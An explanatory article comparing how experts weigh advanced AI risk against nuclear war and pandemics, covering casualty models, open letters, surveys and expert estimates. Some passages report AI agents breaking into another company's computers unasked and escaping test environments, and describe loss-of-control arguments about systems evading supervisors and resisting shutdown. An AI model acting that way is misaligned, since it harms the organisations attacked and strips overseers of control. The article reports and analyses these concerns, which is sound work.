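# How AI experts compare the dangers of advanced AI with those of nuclear and other weapons

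## What is being compared when AI is set beside nuclear weapons?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that normally takes human thought, such as writing, programming or planning. In recent years, many of the scientists who build these systems have compared the harm that more capable versions might do with the harm of nuclear weapons. Others in the field call the comparison a mistake. Their opinions reach the public through open letters, polls of researchers and forecasting tournaments. A 2023 open letter named AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk of extinction, and one poll used all-out nuclear war as its measure of catastrophe. In the tournaments, forecasters give numerical estimates of each danger.

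The fear that a technology might end the human species began with the nuclear bomb. Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell were warning of extinction by nuclear war in the 1950s. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, date the academic study of such dangers to a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and they count AI that does not share human aims among the most discussed dangers in that field today. Nuclear war was therefore the natural comparison when researchers began to worry about AI, though the comparison is less exact than it looks.

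### The nuclear yardstick

Nuclear weapons have killed people in war twice, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF), which has followed the survivors' health for decades, estimates in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* that 90,000 to 166,000 people died in Hiroshima and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki within two to four months, or 150,000 to 246,000 in total. The ranges are wide because military records burned or were lost, whole families died, leaving nobody to report their deaths, and nobody knows how many forced labourers were in either city. The City of Hiroshima estimates that about 140,000 of the roughly 350,000 people there when the bomb fell had died by the end of 1945.

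The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert.

Nobody has fought a war with arsenals of this size, so estimates of the death toll come from models. The largest estimates depend on nuclear winter, in which bombs set cities on fire and the soot rises into the stratosphere, above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out. The soot blocks sunlight for years, the ground cools, and harvests fail in countries that took no part in the war. Modelling from 2022 estimated the effects of this soot on the food supply for several hypothetical wars, three of which appear below. A kiloton is the explosive energy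 of a thousand tons of TNT; the Hiroshima bomb released about fifteen.

| Imagined war | Weapons used on cities | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller case | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger case | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies against Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

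In the largest war modelled, calories from the main crops fall by around 90% within three or four years, and famine threatens about fifteen people for every one the explosions kill. The modellers assumed that countries stop trading food, that half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people, and that each country divides its food into rations just large enough to keep a person alive. They used the 2010 population, about 6.7 billion in the countries covered. Different assumptions about trade or rationing would change the totals.

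The reliability of the famine figures is disputed. The US Congress requested an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did not run its own models or consider radioactive fallout. It examined each step from nuclear war to famine and found large unknowns at most of them: how much material in a modern city would burn, how high the smoke would rise, how quickly rain would remove it as it rose, and how governments and markets would react. These uncertainties accumulate, so the number of deaths, which depends on all the earlier steps, is the least certain. The committee also proposed 2,000 warheads as a plausible baseline for a large war, less than half the number in the table's last row, and judged that a state would more probably use about half of its arsenal than all of it.

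According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, scientists largely agree that a great mass of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about whether that much soot would get there. Researchers at universities and civilian laboratories tend to expect severe cooling, while researchers at the laboratories that design American warheads tend to doubt it. Ross is more sympathetic to the civilian side but grants that the uncertainties are real. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

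"All-out nuclear war" could therefore mean anything from hundreds of millions of deaths, if the explosions cause most of them, to around five billion, if the famine models are right. Two people who both call AI "as bad as nuclear war" may have in mind death tolls that differ more than tenfold. Even in the worst case in the table, more than a billion people would still have food. On these figures, a nuclear war would be the worst event in recorded history but would not end humanity. That distinction matters when a newspaper reports answers to a survey question about extinction as a comparison with nuclear war.

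### Pandemics as the yardstick for biological weapons

Biological weapons have no event comparable to Hiroshima from which to estimate deaths, so natural pandemics serve as the measure. For COVID-19, the latest and best documented pandemic, WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million deaths above the expected number from 2020 to 2023, about three times the 7.0 million that countries reported as deaths from the disease. *Comparison of Estimated Excess Deaths in New York City* (Faust, Lin and del Rio, 2020) gives a worldwide toll of about 50 million for the 1918 influenza.

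The plague of the fourteenth century killed a far larger share of the world's population. *Global surveillance, travel, and trade during a pandemic* estimates 75 to 200 million deaths among about 475 million people, or roughly a sixth to two fifths of humanity. Diseases new to a population can kill an even larger share. *The Role of Indigenous Epidemic Folk Stories in Shaping Adaptive Disease-Related Behaviors* puts the loss among the Indigenous peoples of the Americas after 1492 at 90%, though conquest and forced labour contributed to it.

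Past pandemics show that disease can kill a large fraction of humanity, but they are an imperfect guide to how many people a deliberate attack would kill. A natural outbreak usually starts in one place, whereas an attacker could release a pathogen in many places at once and could choose or alter it for the purpose. However, medicine has advanced a great deal since 1918, and an engineered germ might fail to spread.

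### Severity, likelihood and the size of the change

When somebody says that AI is "as consequential as nuclear weapons", they may be making a claim about severity (the worst that AI could do is as bad as the worst that nuclear weapons could do), likelihood (disaster from AI is at least as probable), or how much AI will change the world overall, benefits included. People constantly conflate these claims in public debate, though one can easily be true without the others.

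Suppose an engineer thinks that an AI system beyond human control could kill everyone alive, about 8 billion people, and that a nuclear war could kill 5 billion. She considers the AI disaster more severe but much less likely, giving it a one in 10,000 chance this century. She gives nuclear war a one in 50 chance, which is 200 times higher. If a pollster asked her whether AI could do as much harm as nuclear war, she would say yes, but if asked which disaster is more probable, she would say nuclear war. A headline based on only one of these answers would misrepresent her view.

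Her low probability does not settle what she should do about the AI disaster. Multiplying each toll by its probability gives an expected loss of 100 million lives for the war and 800,000 for the AI disaster, which is much smaller but still very large. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat Bostrom's argument that preventing an extreme disaster can be worth a great deal even if the disaster is improbable, because the loss would be so large. The argument is stronger if one also counts the people who would never be born. But the probability may be too uncertain for the calculation to help. If the best estimate is "somewhere between one in a thousand and one in a billion", the expected loss is anywhere between 8 million lives and 8, which is too wide a range to guide her decision.

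Saying that AI will change the world more than nuclear weapons did is different from saying that it is more dangerous. Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of AI, has proposed viewing AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which enters every industry and changes how states, companies and citizens deal with one another. Electricity has arguably changed the world more than the atomic bomb has, but hardly anyone would call it more dangerous. Likewise, a scientist who expects AI to matter more in history than nuclear weapons may mean this mostly as good news. Warheads have no comparable civilian use, whereas an AI system that helps find a cure for a disease may, with little alteration, help someone make the disease worse. This is one reason why lessons from arms control only partly apply to AI.

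### Three routes to harm

Experts who agree that AI could do as much damage as nuclear weapons may still be thinking of quite different events. In some, AI is part of the weapons themselves or of nuclear command, the system of people, sensors and communications a state uses to decide on and carry out a launch. In others, people use AI to help them build weapons or plan attacks, which specialists call misuse. In a third group, usually called loss of control, AI systems do the damage themselves, against their developers' intentions, and nobody can stop or correct them.

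ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites a 2025 report from RAND, an American policy research institute. The RAND researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because nuclear command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if states build AI models into the chain of decision or if an AI system gains unauthorised access to it.

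Misuse requires only a person with bad intentions and a capable enough AI assistant, not a change in military practice. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said in September 2026 that its systems had blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The company acknowledged that such work can serve vaccine research as well as an attack. In RAND's scenario for a biological attack, people oversee and carry out every step, from designing new pathogens in a laboratory to carrying them to several places and infecting large populations. According to ABC News, many AI researchers see the main danger in what people, groups and states would do to their enemies with the help of AI.

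Loss of control is the hardest of these dangers to picture, and the one that most divides opinion. It could happen without any malice on the AI's part. In a well-known thought experiment, a system whose only goal is to make paper clips turns the whole Earth into paper-clip factories, because its goal sets no limits on what it may use. The less fanciful worry is that AI models will act without permission, coordinate with one another and evade the people who supervise them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over these concerns, has conceded that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on a risk council at OpenAI, another large developer, dismisses the arguments as science fiction. Researchers who model nuclear war can trace how a warhead starts a fire, the fire produces a soot cloud and the cloud causes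 a harvest to fail, and they can argue about each step. No such chain is generally accepted for loss of control, so people who estimate its probability are, in effect, each assuming a different account of how it would happen.

The routes by which AI could cause a disaster overlap with one another and with nuclear war itself. If an AI system in a command centre mistakes a flock of birds for missiles and a nuclear war follows, the deaths could be attributed to both AI and nuclear weapons. A survey respondent who must choose one has to guess which the designers meant. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI might also raise the danger without directly triggering a disaster, for instance if a race between great powers to develop it damages their relations and makes war more likely. They call such an influence a risk factor, a term they take from the philosopher Toby Ord, and argue that AI of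 the kind that existed in 2022 could already act as one. Someone who counts risk factors will give AI a larger role in future disasters than someone who counts only the disasters that an AI system directly causes.

### The terms that surveys use

Most of the predictions concern systems that do not exist yet, and researchers use two names for them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary, and a strict one can change the expected date by decades. AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI scientists, uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in its surveys to mean unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work.

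Here, "catastrophe" means harm on the scale of a large war or pandemic, short of extinction. Studies set the threshold at different points, which affects which events count. A threshold of one tenth of humanity killed would include the fourteenth-century plague but not COVID-19, which killed a far smaller share.

An extinction-level outcome is human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. Bostrom had similarly counted as existential any disaster that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord's later definition is about as broad: the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both cover a world in which billions of people live on under a tyranny they can never throw off, so a respondent who gives a 10% probability to an outcome of this kind may think human extinction is less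 likely than that.

### Ten answers and three headlines

Surveys of experts usually summarize the answers instead of listing them all, and the choice of summary can change what readers conclude. Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance that AI will cause an extinction-level outcome, and their answers, in order, are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50%.

The median is the middle answer, with as many answers below it as above. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which are both 5% here, so the median is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers, which is 103 divided by 10, or 10.3%. The share at or above a threshold is the percentage of people whose answers reach it. Four of the ten gave at least 10%, so that share is 40%.

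A newspaper could truthfully report that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction, that researchers on average put the chance at about 10%, or that four in ten put it at 10% or more. Readers would probably find the last version the most alarming, though all three summarize the same ten people's answers.

Unusual answers also affect the summaries differently. If the most worried researcher had said 90% instead of 50%, the mean would rise to 14.3%, while the median and the share would not change. If that researcher had not replied, the mean of the remaining nine would fall to 5.9% and the median would still be 5%. That one answer accounts for almost half of the original mean. This is why many analysts prefer the median for such questions, but the median has a weakness too, since it would still be 5% if the four most worried researchers had all answered 99%. The share depends on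 exactly where the threshold is set. Two researchers answered exactly 10%, so counting only answers above 10%, instead of at least 10%, lowers the share from 40% to 20%.

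## What have AI scientists declared together, and what does a signature show?

A joint letter is a single text with a list of the people who accepted it, whereas a survey's median or mean summarizes many separate answers. AI scientists have issued such letters since 2015, and several mention nuclear weapons, though not always to make the same point.

### Autonomous weapons as a revolution in warfare

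On 28 July 2015, at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires, researchers released an open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The signatories noted that others had called these weapons "the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms" (letter reproduced in full by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, 2015).

With that phrase, the signatories compared autonomous weapons with the bomb as a change in how wars are fought, not in how much damage a single weapon can do. Where they contrasted the two directly, they said that nuclear weapons need materials that are costly and hard to obtain, while autonomous weapons do not. They therefore expected every major military power to mass-produce autonomous weapons, and terrorists and warlords to buy them on the black market. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous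 weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

The size of the list depends on the date and on who counts as an expert. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed at the launch, according to *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), an announcement by CSER, a research centre in Cambridge. An early tally in the Stop Killer Robots copy has 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 (about 15%) from AI and robotics researchers. The total on the Future of Life Institute's signing page, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), later reached 34,378. More than 100 leaders of AI and robotics companies repeated the warning of a "third revolution" in a later letter to the United Nations, according to the broadcaster DW.

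### One sentence about extinction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its 31,810 signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. But *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a comparison of such texts, names Elon Musk as the only leader of an AI company to support it. Two months later, several of the leaders who had not signed the letter signed a shorter text, which mentioned extinction but asked for no restrictions.

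On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of computing's Turing Award, and the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Some signatories were specialists in the other dangers the statement names. Alan Robock has spent much of his career studying nuclear winter, and Angela Kane once led the United Nations' work on disarmament.

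The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records that leaders from Meta had not signed. It also explains that the Center confirmed each name by email or through personal contact. This mattered because, according to a report carried by techyes, some people on the first list for the earlier pause letter had not signed it.

The sentence includes no probability, so someone who gives AI a 1% chance of ending humanity can sign it, and so can someone who gives it 50%. Even a 1% chance of losing everyone may well deserve a worldwide effort. The text excludes only those who think the risk is zero or too small to bother with. A missing name doesn't imply a low estimate either. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% might refuse to sign because she wants governments to deal first with the harm that AI already does.

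"Alongside" is just as vague. It puts three dangers on one list without implying that they are equal. The sentence mentions AI only as a cause of extinction, its worst outcome, but gives no severity for pandemics or nuclear war. A signatory could therefore believe that the worst AI disaster would be worse than a nuclear war but much less likely. The headline of the Center's own press release described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size that is not in the sentence people signed.

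The organisers explained the statement mostly by its aims. In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, they wrote that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe dangers, and that they hoped to open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts took those dangers seriously. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement to an online forum, they also hoped to widen the range of views people can express without seeming extreme. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director and a signatory, used the nuclear comparison to discuss timing and effort, calling for "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb" and for as much international cooperation as the world had devoted to preventing nuclear war. None of this depends on AI and nuclear war being equally large risks. According to another report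 on techyes, the organisers kept the text short to make it as widely acceptable as possible.

Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award and then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign. He doubts that AI threatens humanity's existence, though he had agreed to the Asilomar Principles, an earlier joint text on AI that the heads of several laboratories also accepted. Other critics objected to such statements in general. The linguist Emily Bender had called the pause letter a "hot mess", partly because talk of doom makes AI companies look powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the May statement was a marketing ploy.

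### The same sentence put to other people

Pollsters have since asked people outside the field whether they agree with the sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports two such polls and adds its own study.

| Who answered | When | Answers | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | about 40% |
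| Audience at a Harvard event, beforehand | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |
| The same audience, afterwards | March 2026 | 89 | 96% |

The event was a public talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 filled in the questionnaire both before and after. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

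These percentages do not establish a trend, because the groups differ in too many ways. The YouGov poll sampled voters across a country, the undergraduates all attended one university, and the people at the talk had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title. The polls also span almost three years in which AI improved a great deal. Chance alone does not explain the gaps. If the voters and undergraduates were random samples, their figures would have margins of error of about 3 and 6 percentage points, far less than the 30 points between them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the high agreement at the event is consistent with growing concern since 2023. It is equally consistent with worried people coming to the talk. The undergraduates also answered after the voters but agreed much less often. The rise from 93% to 96% compares the same people, but they had just listened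 to one of the study's authors make his case, and some may have felt pressure to agree.

The event study is more useful for checking what agreement with the sentence means. The audience also estimated the probability of an extinction-level outcome from AI, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Before the talk, only 57% put it at 40% or higher, although 93% agreed with the sentence. So at least 36% of the audience agreed while putting the risk below 40%. Even in this unusually worried audience, agreement did not reliably show how large people thought the risk was.

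### Superintelligence and the pace of research

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories that day, and the Institute later reported almost 65,000. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did researchers at several leading AI companies, Prince Harry, the political commentator Steve Bannon and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Institute's list of prominent signatories does not include Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, all of whom had signed in 2023.

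The statement mentions neither nuclear weapons nor extinction, and its supporters interpret it in different ways. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects some of their comments. Bengio described what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry saw no need to build it. Russell called the statement a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense".

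On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies made a narrower request in "Pacing the Frontier", which Nolan (2026) reported on in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that capabilities would then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of this work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed.

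A first-day copy of the list, preserved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes comments from 70 of the signatories. Three drew on nuclear history. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway chain reaction. Will Yager of Anthropic likened AI to splitting the atom because it could bring both great benefit and great harm. Alex Zhao of OpenAI recalled that the Manhattan Project's scientists tested their bomb despite a fear that it might ignite the atmosphere, and he worried that rivalry with China would lead to similar gambles. None of them compared how many people AI and nuclear weapons might kill.

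The comments also show that people with different views signed the same text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded from such comments that the signatories did not agree with one another.

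Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was partly deliberate. He says people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger, and that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer of them. Soares, whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He said the letter's remark that a good future is "not guaranteed" conceals a disagreement among experts over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90%. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's models breaking into other companies' computers or future machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz may well be right that vagueness won signatures, but it also means each signature reveals less about the signer's views.

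A joint paper usually commits its authors to more detail. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists 22 researchers as authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Those from the companies signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026). LeCun took no part (HotNews.ro, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*).

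The authors define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven research that compresses years of progress into months or less. Their argument depends on whether extra research labour can outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and they measure this with a quantity called r. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed it, progress would be ten times faster than today within about 18 months. The authors acknowledge that the data are limited, and that shortages of computing power or tasks that resist automation could hold progress back. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that they consider the explosion far from certain.

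They write that such an explosion "could be the most consequential technological development in history". This claim is about how much the world would change, including through medical cures, and doesn't mean that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. They name human extinction as an extreme result of losing control over AI but attach no probability to it.

Another letter followed on 13 October 2026, after AI models had broken out of test environments and into other organizations' computers. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell. They asked developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from outside networks by default, and called for an international body to set containment standards and record failures. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body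 to enforce safety standards* (2026), LeCun did not sign and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to humanity's existence.

### What a list of names can establish

These documents are good evidence that serious people hold the view in question. In May 2023, leading scientists and the heads of the companies publicly put their names to a worry about extinction from AI, so nobody could reasonably claim after that that only outsiders shared it. A public signature also shows colleagues that they are not alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed "Pacing the Frontier" partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Signing may have felt risky to some, since 267 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list withheld their names.

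A list of names doesn't show how common a view is, because it leaves out everyone who did not sign. "Pacing the Frontier" is unusual because Andrew Trask tried to estimate what share of each company's employees signed it. He divided the number of signatures from each company by the number of employees LinkedIn showed for it, and Mowshowitz reproduces his figures.

| Company | Employees | Signatures | Share who signed |
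|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | about 4% |

The 96% of staff who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree. Some may never have seen the letter, and others may have feared for their jobs or thought the request too weak. If everyone who signed meant it, the share of employees who agreed could be anything from 4% to 100%. The higher rate at Anthropic might reflect greater concern there, or more people may simply have passed the letter round.

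Adding the letters together does not solve the problem, since the same people sign repeatedly. Hinton and Bengio, for example, appear on the 2023 sentence, the 2025 statement, the September 2026 paper and the October 2026 letter. Organisers sometimes overlook these limits. When the superintelligence statement came out, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence, and experts want to ban it". The 95% appears to be everyone in the Institute's poll except the 5% who supported unregulated development, which is not the same as everyone who opposes a race. His claim about experts was true of those who had signed, but the list was not evidence of what other experts wanted.

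To find out what non-signers think, researchers have to choose a group in advance and question its members, whether or not they would sign a letter. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A survey can show what share of a field holds a view, which a letter cannot, but only if the people who answer resemble those who do not.

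## On what grounds do experts call AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons, or deny it?

Signatures and survey answers record views without the reasons for them, which experts give in interviews, essays and studies.

Several of the best-known people who fear AI say they are worried about future systems, not the models on sale today. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans at more than 10% over the next decade, but calls the risk from current models "low", according to NDTV (2026). Stuart Russell also exempts current systems, saying in Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026) that for the next year or two he worries more about misuse, such as a terrorist attack with AI's help. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared present AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if they are badly designed. He thought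 the most powerful systems might later look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials".

In Digi.no's *KI er som kjernefysiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian news report, Yoshua Bengio says that controlling AI is an international political challenge, as controlling nuclear weapons is. Geoffrey Hinton has recently compared AI with nuclear power stations rather than bombs. In an autumn 2026 interview, reported in Romanian in Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, he likened that summer's incidents with OpenAI's systems to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He expects an AI "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027, by which he means something like a huge power cut or a week without a working financial system, from which the world could recover.

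Some of these people also estimate the risk as a percentage. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several estimates, and Hinton gave his in April 2025 in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*.

| Expert | Estimate | What it is an estimate of |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% in the next decade | AI kills all humans |
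| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | 10–20% | AI eventually takes control from humans |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom", which people define differently |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | no figure, but "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom" |

The first three figures look alike but concern different events. Hinton's would include a future in which people live on under machines they can't overrule, while Hubinger's would not. Hinton has also called any such estimate "a wild guess". He gives one anyway to convey that the risk is serious, saying in an interview reported in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. LeCun's remark is about likelihood, not severity.

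Some experts who reject the comparison still think AI is dangerous. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds that the nuclear analogy fails in important respects, yet she wants strict limits on AI that improves itself. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's centre for international security, calls for urgent policy but warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the "all-or-nothing thinking" of the arms race. It suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison.

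### Has anyone learned to control nuclear weapons?

Jacob Coxon made the most direct claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. After leaving Anthropic, he told Fox News in September 2026 that "we know how to control nuclear weapons" but "we don't yet know how to control AI". NDTV reports that he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and called AI possibly the most dangerous technology humans have ever made.

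Gibbons explains that American officials use the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control, so that nobody steals one or launches one by mistake. Soldiers guard the weapons, and technical systems prevent unauthorized use. AI companies do almost the opposite, because they make money by getting their models to as many users as possible. Gibbons acknowledges some restraint, such as a limited first release of one of Anthropic's Mythos models so that trusted organizations could repair weaknesses in their software. She still concludes that surety looks much easier to achieve for warheads than for advanced AI.

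The nuclear record is less reassuring than Coxon's first sentence. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Several safety devices on one of them failed, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

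*Foreign Affairs*, Minval Politika's Russian version of an article in the American journal of that name, describes how close the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came to nuclear war. American officials planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there. A Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to escort it carried nuclear weapons.

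People have therefore kept nuclear weapons under control so far, partly by luck. A simple calculation shows how little the peaceful years prove. If the chance of nuclear war were 3.6% every year, the world would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 81 years without one. So the period since 1945 cannot by itself rule out an annual risk of that size, which would make a nuclear war more likely than not within two decades. (The calculation assumes that the risk is the same each year, which it surely wasn't.)

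Coxon's claim is more convincing if it is limited to how well engineers can make each technology safe. Engineers understand why a bomb explodes. After accidents like the one at Goldsboro they could find the part that had nearly failed, and they later gave weapons coded locks and components that disable the bomb in a fire. Nobody has a comparable method for AI. Hubinger, who publicly supported Coxon, said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI system more capable than people would obey them. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, is less pessimistic. He told AFP that "the situation is still controllable", though he too wants governments to regulate AI.

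The US president alone may order a nuclear launch, and Gibbons sees a similar concentration of power in the heads of AI companies, who decide when to release a model. She finds the analogy useful up to this point. But voters choose the president, Congress can remove him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas the head of an AI company answers mainly to investors.

### Could an AI system act without an order?

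A nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody uses it or something sets it off. Hinton worries mainly that advanced AI will not be passive in this way. He compares its developers to people raising a tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure it will not want to kill them when it grows up.

Hinton explained his reasoning in an interview with Channel 4 News, which 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* reports in Bulgarian. Companies train AI systems to be ever more intelligent and more determined to reach their goals. A system that is good at reaching goals becomes good at getting past obstacles, including people who might switch it off or change its task. If it came to see humanity as an obstacle, Hinton says, it could easily get rid of us. The argument requires only a capable system whose goal conflicts with what people want, not one that is conscious or hates us.

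Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has long doubted that such a system is plausible. In a 2023 public debate against Bengio, and in earlier writing, she questioned whether a machine could be smart enough to outwit humanity yet fail to understand what its makers meant. LeCun, her partner in that debate, argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build machines whose goals keep them subordinate to humans.

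The usual answer to Mitchell is that understanding what people want differs from wanting it too, since a swindler also understands his victim's wishes. LeCun's argument is harder to answer in general, because it depends on whether engineers can reliably give an AI system the goals they intend. OpenAI's engineers failed to do so in July 2026, when the company's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. One break-in by today's systems shows that an AI system can attack somebody without an order, which no bomb can do, but it does not show that future systems will be uncontrollable.

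An attack on another company's computers falls far short of taking over the world. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of scientists, concluded that today's AI systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

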